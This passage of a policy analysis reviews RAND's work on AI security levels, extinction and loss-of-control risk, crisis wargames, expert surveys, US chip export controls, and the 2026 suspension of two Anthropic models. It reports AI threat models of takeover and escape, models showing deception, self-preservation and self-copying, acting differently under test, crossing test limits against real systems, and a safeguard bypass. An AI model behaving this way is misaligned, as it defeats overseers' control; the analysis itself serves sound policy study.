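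The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but not on SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 would already stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The contents of SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national-security agencies.

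RAND designed the levels to fit the voluntary safety policies that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish in 2023. Those policies promised stronger security for more dangerous models but did not yet give concrete plans for it. The levels fill that gap, but RAND presented them as a guide for security teams, not an enforced standard, so a company that claims to have reached a level has assessed itself.

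A sequel, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), extends the five levels to the know-how behind a model, which is harder to protect because an engineer can reveal some of it in a short conversation. RAND cautiously estimates that most frontier developers might already follow the lower levels' practices, but it does not establish whether any particular company does. Even if the estimate is right, those levels offer little protection against the Chinese state, the thief that worries the national-security camp most.

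The people who helped with the 2024 report came from both national security and AI safety. RAND thanked Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, who had both held senior cybersecurity posts in the Biden White House. It also thanked Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two well-known safety researchers, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. One peer reviewer worked at CNAS and the other, Michael Vermeer, at RAND.

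The national-security and AI safety camps could agree on securing models because a secure server keeps an American model away from the Chinese government and a dangerous model away from anyone who would run it without safeguards. It might also hinder a model that tried to copy itself to another computer, but RAND's report covers only theft by human attackers, whom it divides into five kinds.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

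Vermeer later led *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the safety camp's worst case that RAND published in May 2025. His team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical at the start. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to rebuild the species.

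The RAND team asked whether AI could use each of three familiar threats to kill every human being. Vermeer describes the work as closer to a set of calculations, while The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes it as three simulations.

The first was nuclear war. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every warhead, because humans are too numerous and too spread out to target directly. The resulting fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

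The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to this, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find a way to kill them too.

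The third threat was deliberate warming of the planet. Carbon dioxide alone would leave some places near the poles habitable, but some industrial gases are far more potent and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to have them made without international monitors noticing.

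Disease and greenhouse gases therefore remained possible routes to extinction, though Vermeer calls both immensely challenging. His team concluded that an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer accepts that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without intending to.

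Critics in the safety camp replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because a conqueror only has to kill enough people to end resistance. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could spend centuries on whatever it did next. It might not need much force if it could deceive or pay people. The critics also asked why a system much cleverer than its opponents would limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of.

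Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison, because a large army had already invaded the Netherlands. It shows that gaining control takes far less killing than extinction does, but not that an AI system could gain control. Still, the critics are right that the study is limited, because RAND chose to study only extinction. Existential risk also includes people surviving under a machine's permanent control, and the study's results have little bearing on that danger.

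The method is also better at showing that extinction is possible than at ruling it out, because one workable route is enough to show the possibility, and there may be routes beyond the three examined. Routes can also be combined. For example, isolated communities might escape a pandemic, but they could not escape a hotter planet. A more capable adversary is more likely to find a route that is not on the list, so the study is more reassuring about systems like today's than about the much more capable ones that the safety camp fears.

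Vermeer's four requirements are more useful because they apply whatever the route. A government could watch for systems that are becoming good at deception, or keep AI away from the controls of chemical plants. But the requirements are linked, because an advance that makes a system better at planning would probably also make it better at persuasion and at running machinery. If each requirement had a 10 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would therefore be higher than the one in 10,000 expected if they were unrelated.

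The safety camp would also dispute the first requirement. It argues that a system could cause extinction while pursuing some other goal, much as people have destroyed species they had nothing against. Factories that released potent gases as waste would heat the planet even if no one intended it. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of a scenario that requires planning and concealment, but a system could plan and conceal things for reasons unrelated to killing people.

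Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. This is a value judgement that the calculations about warheads and gases do not settle. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept all the calculations and still want to stop AI development. Vermeer does recommend AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless.

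### Disagreement inside RAND

RAND has no official view on how dangerous AI is. At an event in early 2024, five of its researchers gave five different answers when naming the risks that worried them most, according to RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024).

Jeff Alstott, whose centre received much of Open Philanthropy's money, feared that AI would give someone the knowledge to bring back smallpox. Jonathan Welburn worried about inequality, with the owners of capital holding all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power. Nidhi Kalra worried more about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality than about AI, though she feared a world in which people could no longer tell fact from fiction. Edward Geist called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity" and gave the example of machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want. Benjamin Boudreaux described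 a "slow-moving catastrophe" in which AI gradually weakens institutions and people's control over their own lives, and he did not expect a sudden disaster.

Only Alstott described a sudden mass killing, and in his example a human carries it out. Geist's example involves a problem that safety researchers study, but he blamed human error as much as the machines. Welburn's answer would fit well in the ethics camp. The five panellists are not a representative sample of RAND's staff, and RAND may have picked them because they disagreed. But their answers show that a year after Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND, a researcher could work on AI there without sharing the safety camp's priorities.

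### Preparing for loss of control

By 2025 RAND was working directly on loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with potentially catastrophic consequences. They consider it increasingly plausible because advanced models have shown early signs of deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

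Their paper treats loss of control as an emergency that governments should plan for, and it follows the stages of a response, starting with detection. Detection now depends mainly on developers' own tests, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because people can use them unobserved.

Someone must then decide whether the problem is serious enough for an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this decision and no consistent approach in companies' published safety policies. The last step is containment. Firewalls and malware protection remain essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

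Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, track large amounts of compute, and protect employees who report dangers. They suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, and they say developers should rehearse their emergency procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. The paper covers systems that resist correction, which CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* left out, but it does not address the view of some in the safety camp that a sufficiently capable system could not be contained at all.

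Safety researchers have moved towards the same kind of planning. A few months later, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published its own guide, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes degrees of loss of control and offers officials tools to prepare for it as a threat to national security. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) complains that almost all research on the subject still concerns prevention. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack.

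Such planning looked less speculative after July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each reported incidents in which a frontier model had crossed the limits of a test and acted against real computer systems. The reports differed widely in detail and rigour, which supports Somani and colleagues' point about the lack of a common approach. People regained control in these cases, so the incidents are evidence that models can get out of a test environment, but not that people can't stop them.

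### The games

RAND became famous in the Cold War for games in which officials played through a nuclear crisis. Its "Infinite Potential" series uses the same kind of game for AGI crises. In one version, players act as the National Security Council's senior members. They hear about a crisis, discuss the options their staffs present, and recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack and the players do not know at first who is responsible. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. For instance, a threat of retaliation might deter Beijing but would not deter software that no one controls. Players therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker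 quickly.

Many players also thought the United States could not cope with such an attack today. If the cause was a rogue AI system that had spread as widely as in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before any crisis.

In another scenario, "Two Moonshots", players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of six runs of the game. The crisis is that China might build AGI first, whereas a safety researcher would be at least as worried that anyone was trying to build it in a year.

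The largest set of games concerned jobs and the economy. In *Infinite Potential*, Sytsma and three RAND colleagues (2026) draw on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm the programmes that support them. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. This concern is closer to those of Welburn and the ethics camp than to fears of extinction.

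RAND wrote job losses and a rebellion by AI agents into the scenarios, so agreement across the 26 games is not evidence that AGI will destroy jobs or that AI agents will rebel. Players told that millions are out of work will naturally say that the safety net is too weak. The games are better evidence of what experienced people look for in a crisis and don't have. Players in four runs asked for a quick way to tell a Chinese attack from a rogue AI, and officials can start work on one without settling how likely either is.

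RAND paid for the economic games from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, so no client had to ask for them.

### Which measures experts favour

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts on AI and policy what could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, including loss of human control. They used the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so they can change their minds without deferring to the most outspoken participants.

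Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They were not enthusiastic about most, and by the last round they had become more doubtful that most were feasible. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may act were among the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

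This result is awkward for RAND's leaders, because their own researchers published evidence that experts had little faith in the kind of rules the leaders had recommended. In 2023, Matheny and Alstott had called for licensing, which is much closer to the measures at the bottom of the list than to those at the top. In testimony to the House Science Committee, Matheny had also recommended risk assessments before companies train models, more tests before release, and controls built into chips to stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards.

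The study is weaker evidence about whether such rules would work. Only twenty-four people took part, and they gave their answers just as President Trump was revoking President Biden's order on AI, when any new federal duty must have seemed unlikely. A measure that scores badly because Congress won't pass it may still be the one that would do the most good. Romanosky and colleagues recommend concentrating on steps that don't need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for faults in AI models.

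Another RAND study uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research to make AI trustworthy could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

Break-even analysis is useful when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. The analyst divides a programme's cost by the loss it might prevent, which gives the reduction in the probability of disaster needed for the programme to pay for itself. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion programme that might prevent a $5 trillion loss would break even if it lowered the chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points. Readers can then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

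The method becomes less helpful as the imagined loss grows. At $50 trillion, the same programme needs a reduction of only 0.02 points, and human extinction has no agreed dollar value. An analyst who wants a useful answer therefore has to stick to disasters with a plausible dollar value, which favours catastrophes a country survives over the kind the safety camp fears most.

### What national-security officials believe

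RAND may have taken up loss of control partly because the people it advises had begun to worry about it. The best evidence of their views comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on emerging threats. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. RAND's Jim Mitre gave the keynote at the survey's launch, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

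Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people to take the survey for *AI and the Future of National Security*, finding them through professional networks and earlier participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 of them completed it. Of those, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government. They had a median of ten years' service.

For one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. About 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

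These figures sound alarming partly because the wording is loose. It arguably covers both a single AI agent that escaped for an afternoon and a permanent takeover. Only 26 per cent of respondents saw a 10 per cent or higher chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Most of these officials seem to expect that people will lose control of some AI systems and that humanity will survive.

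The survey's most quoted finding also needs careful reading. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents rate the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of everyone who took part.

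Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already care about AI risk. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, so the survey cannot represent the Pentagon or the State Department as a whole. Opinion may also have shifted since the survey closed, because the incidents in which frontier models acted outside their tests came to light only afterwards. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

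The respondents still seem to rank their worries as the national-security camp does. Seventy-two per cent put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats that AI poses to the United States, while 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Fifty-four per cent thought that AI would raise the risk of escalation with China. Respondents disagreed about whether to race or hold back. They also feared, Cybersecurity Dive reports, that a government dependent on the AI industry's expertise would be open to capture by it, a concern that applies to think tanks as well as companies.

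### Whether RAND became a safety institution

Part of RAND now asks the safety camp's questions, such as how to contain a rogue AI system and whether machines could cause human extinction. Few defence researchers were asking these ten years ago. RAND also has direct links to people in the safety camp. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a well-known statement of the camp's case, appears among RAND's publications on its website and warns of an "irreversible loss of human control". Jan Brauner, who co-wrote it, gave RAND as an affiliation in the earlier version by Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023).

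RAND's methods come mostly from defence research. Safety researchers typically run experiments on models, argue from theory about how a very capable system would behave, or ask forecasters to estimate the probability of disaster. RAND mainly uses interviews, games and Delphi panels, along with the kind of calculation it once applied to nuclear war. Vermeer doubted that forecasts of extinction, many of them between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100, helped policymakers much, so his team asked what an AI system would physically have to do to cause it. That made the study easier to check, but it could not easily account for an adversary that does something nobody has thought of.

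RAND and the safety camp differ most in their conclusions. Both recommend secure weights, outside tests, incident reporting and more safety research, but many in the safety camp also want to stop or slow development of the most capable systems until someone knows how to control them. Barnett's proposal for a fixed cap on training is one version of this. Vermeer rejects a shutdown, Romanosky's experts had little faith in compulsory rules, and Somani and colleagues mostly plan for a failure that may happen anyway. In his own testimony, Matheny proposed using chips to block unsafe training, which is the closest of these positions to the safety camp's.

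RAND's researchers also tend to justify safety by its benefits to the United States. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* applies Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are unavoidable in complex technological systems. If AI keeps causing accidents, the country that copes with them best could end up ahead of the one that won the initial race to build it. Resilience and risk management would then be sources of strategic advantage, "not merely responses to safety concerns". *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that nobody can know how AI will develop, and that policymakers should therefore compare strategies without relying on a single forecast.

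This reasoning gives an official who cares only about competition with China a reason to pay for safety. It applies only to accidents that a country can recover from, because the better-prepared country gains no advantage otherwise. If the safety camp is right about loss of control, recovery may be impossible, and the case for preventing it would have to rest on something other than rivalry.

On this evidence, RAND gained a substantial safety programme without becoming a safety institution. Its researchers disagree about the danger, and most of its work on loss of control aims to help the American government survive a crisis. Donors helped put the subject on RAND's agenda, but RAND has published some of the better-known arguments against the remedies that a safety institution would be expected to support.

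## Chips for China and the suspension of American models, 2025 and 2026

The US government changed its policy on exporting AI chips four times between January 2025 and November 2026. It announced limits on sales to most of the world, dropped them, let Nvidia sell China a chip that earlier controls had blocked, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. In June 2026 it also applied export law to two models made by Anthropic, an American company. National-security analysts criticised most of these decisions, though not always for the same reasons.

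### Limits for most of the world

Earlier controls on AI chips mainly targeted China, so a Chinese company could still try to get the chips through a third country. In January 2025 the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip sales that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. A cloud company could build beyond that cap if it met American security standards and kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries.

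Lennart Heim, who had co-written the 2024 paper on why compute is easy to govern, analysed the system for RAND in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He asked whether export controls could create a global AI industry led by the United States, a much larger aim than keeping chips from the Chinese army. The framework offered chips in exchange for security. An American cloud company that followed the rules could build in Brazil beyond the national cap, though it could put no more than about 7 per cent of its AI computing power there. This works only while buyers have no other supplier. In 2025 Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but the caps gave many countries a reason to hope that it soon would.

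The framework also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered models with private weights that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order on AI.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The administration said the framework had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It promised a replacement but did not settle what the replacement would contain. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that companies spent the next year and a half unsure which parts of the old framework still applied.

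### Selling the H200

In January 2026 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is well ahead of anything China can buy at home, though it is not Nvidia's best chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips as imports instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required each chip to be tested in an American laboratory before going to China. The next day, Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on H200s and on a similar chip from AMD. A chip made in Taiwan is therefore taxed when it arrives in the United States for testing.

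The rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders calculated how many chips this allowed. Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s, and they assumed that 85 per cent had gone to American users, so China could buy half that number, or 850,000. Adding AMD's chips brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025.

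Egan and Sanders expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two forecasts that imply about 230,000 and 550,000. The permitted sales could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to four times China's own production. Even on the higher forecast, they would more than double China's supply of new chips.

Egan and Sanders considered the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Exporters had to certify that no military user would get access to the chips, but Huawei had probably already used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Exporters also had to describe how their customers would screen people using the chips over the internet. Chinese law obliges companies to help the army and the security services, so a company such as Alibaba is unlikely to report them to Washington.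 Egan and Sanders cited CSET's finding that most of the Chinese military's regular AI suppliers were private companies, which makes a ban on military buyers even harder to apply.

They also conceded that America's lead will still widen if American compute keeps tripling every year and sales to China stay fixed. But the administration can approve sales above the cap at any time, and they expected chipmakers to use the H200 as a precedent for selling better chips.

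### American companies short of chips

By the spring of 2026, CNAS analysts were also arguing against the sales on the grounds that American companies were short of chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on building AI data centres. Five American technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion that year, mostly on AI, but TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, could not keep up. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing normally gets cheaper as newer chips appear.

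In these conditions, chips sent to China leave fewer for American companies and their allies. The best evidence is what Nvidia did in March 2026. When regulatory uncertainty stalled its H200 sales to China, it moved manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. The trade-off may not be one for one, because the newer chips use a different TSMC process.

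The argument will no longer hold once the shortage ends, and TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. It also cannot rest on scarcity alone, because CNAS wants the United States to export chips "aggressively" to allies, which also leaves fewer for American buyers. Google, a CNAS donor with an interest in the matter, is among the companies that say they are short of chips, but TSMC and the memory-chip makers report the same shortage.

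CNAS treats faster American AI progress as a benefit of keeping the chips in the United States. Someone in the safety camp could support the same export limits but see faster progress as a drawback.

### Renting chips in other countries

A company can rent a chip over the internet without importing it, and Chinese developers had used this loophole to run their work on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Egan and Sanders had warned in January that it was virtually impossible to stop forbidden users from reaching chips through the cloud. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to restrict the practice, and it took effect three days later.

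Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s (4,992 units each) or fewer than 800 H100s. The largest training runs of 2025 used 100,000 chips. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

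Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports, which gives them an advantage over local cloud providers. All five countries had been in the capped group under the diffusion framework. The new rule formally repealed most of that framework but brought back some of its approach.

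BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, may explain why BIS did not write this one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, had paused its investigation of the company after hearing from Nvidia's lawyer and delayed sanctions for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted action. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies a week after the new rule.

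The Commerce Department could still license H200 sales to China. If a chip is too dangerous for a Chinese company to rent in Malaysia, it is hard to see why the same company should be able to buy one for use in Shanghai.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his supporters argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep needing them, which gives Washington leverage. If sales are cut off, they say, Chinese companies will spend the money on Huawei's chips instead. Huang has a commercial interest, but security analysts have also made this argument. In 2021, CSET's Saif Khan wanted to continue civilian sales for much the same reason.

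Beijing's response to the H200 is the main evidence against the argument that sales would make Chinese companies dependent on American chips. When the H200 became available, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter China, and the government told technology companies to buy them only "unless necessary", while discussing exceptions for research. Egan and Sanders think this sustained demand for Huawei's chips and left China free to cut off American imports once it no longer needed them. A government that restricts purchases this way is unlikely to let its companies become dependent. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Emily Harding of CSIS said that some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's chip industry.

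The claim that controls have spurred China's industry has more support. Imran Khalid, in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), points to China's maturing toolmakers and Huawei's plans to make 7 nm chips in Shenzhen on a commercial scale, though SMIC had already reached 7 nm in 2022. A more serious sign is that China has apparently built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, according to a Reuters report noted by CNAS. A prototype is still far from reliable chip production, but it casts some doubt on Khan's forecast that China would not catch up in lithography.

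Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for CSIS. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in its own innovation.

### How much the controls could achieve

Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Under the second, it cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table gives Rhodium's estimate of the American lead in 2030 under each policy.

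| American policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But if the controls themselves cause China's production to grow quickly, the right comparison is between strict controls with fast growth and permissive rules with slow growth. The American lead is fivefold in both cases, so the controls would not have increased that lead by 2030.

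That would happen only if access to American chips persuaded Beijing to neglect its own industry. The treatment of the H200 suggests that it would not, and Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance. Controls may speed up Chinese chip production somewhat, but probably not enough to cancel their effect.

The timing matters just as much. In 2027, strict controls would give the United States a twelvefold lead, compared with sevenfold under the permissive policy. That year will matter most to people who expect AI systems to start building their own successors within a year or two and to give the leading country a permanent advantage. Those who expect AI's effects to build up slowly will care more about 2030 and after, when the result depends heavily on Chinese factories. Joseph Webster's sprinters and marathoners could accept the same projections and still disagree about the policy.

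These projections cover only compute, and a good model depends on other things too. American companies already have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet Chinese models have been catching up. That suggests chip controls slow Chinese developers less than the compute gap implies, though nobody knows how close their models would be if they had free access to Nvidia's best chips.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

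On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defence. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Bessent. On Friday 12 June, after about a day of hurried talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

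The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as charging that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

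Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The department wrote that the company had made "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

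Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the problem. But the government published none, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks said, those models should have worried officials too. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models. It is therefore reasonable to suspect retaliation, though nobody has proved it.

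### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein notes that the department had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and named no military use. It also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

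The weak point is the word "release". Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

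Rozenshtein was more willing to accept the government's position. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone develop a cyber weapon. But that would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter restricted whole models. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered such use.

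Commerce had also given up the category that fitted best, the control on model weights, when it abandoned the diffusion framework. That control would have been little help anyway, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers while people used the model. The November rule on renting chips avoids this problem by requiring a license to ship the chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies, but using a chatbot involves no equivalent shipment.

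### Security analysts against the order

Public support for the suspension came mainly from officials. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Security analysts outside the government were much more critical.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy institute founded by Eric Schmidt, made the most detailed criticism in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He objected that a report from one company to a cabinet secretary had set off a worldwide shutdown, with no independent check and no public record. Foreign customers who can't predict when an American model will disappear may choose a cheaper Chinese one.

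Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside experts checking the results. If someone reported a serious flaw in a released model, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger; a narrow bypass, for example, might need only a patch and monitoring.

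Rasser's proposal is close to what RAND's Jeff Alstott recommended to the Senate in 2023, when he proposed independent assessors with the power to hold back unsafe models. Alstott was worried about what the models might do, whereas Rasser makes his proposal largely because he wants American AI to be predictable enough to sell abroad.

One objection is that politicians or companies could capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June order was an example of capture, because the outcome depended on which executive could reach which official. That is a good argument against the existing process, but it doesn't show that an agency would resist the same pressure. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and a leader whom the commerce secretary can dismiss. His proposals for fixed terms, secure funding and judicial review would help,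 but Congress would have to pass them.

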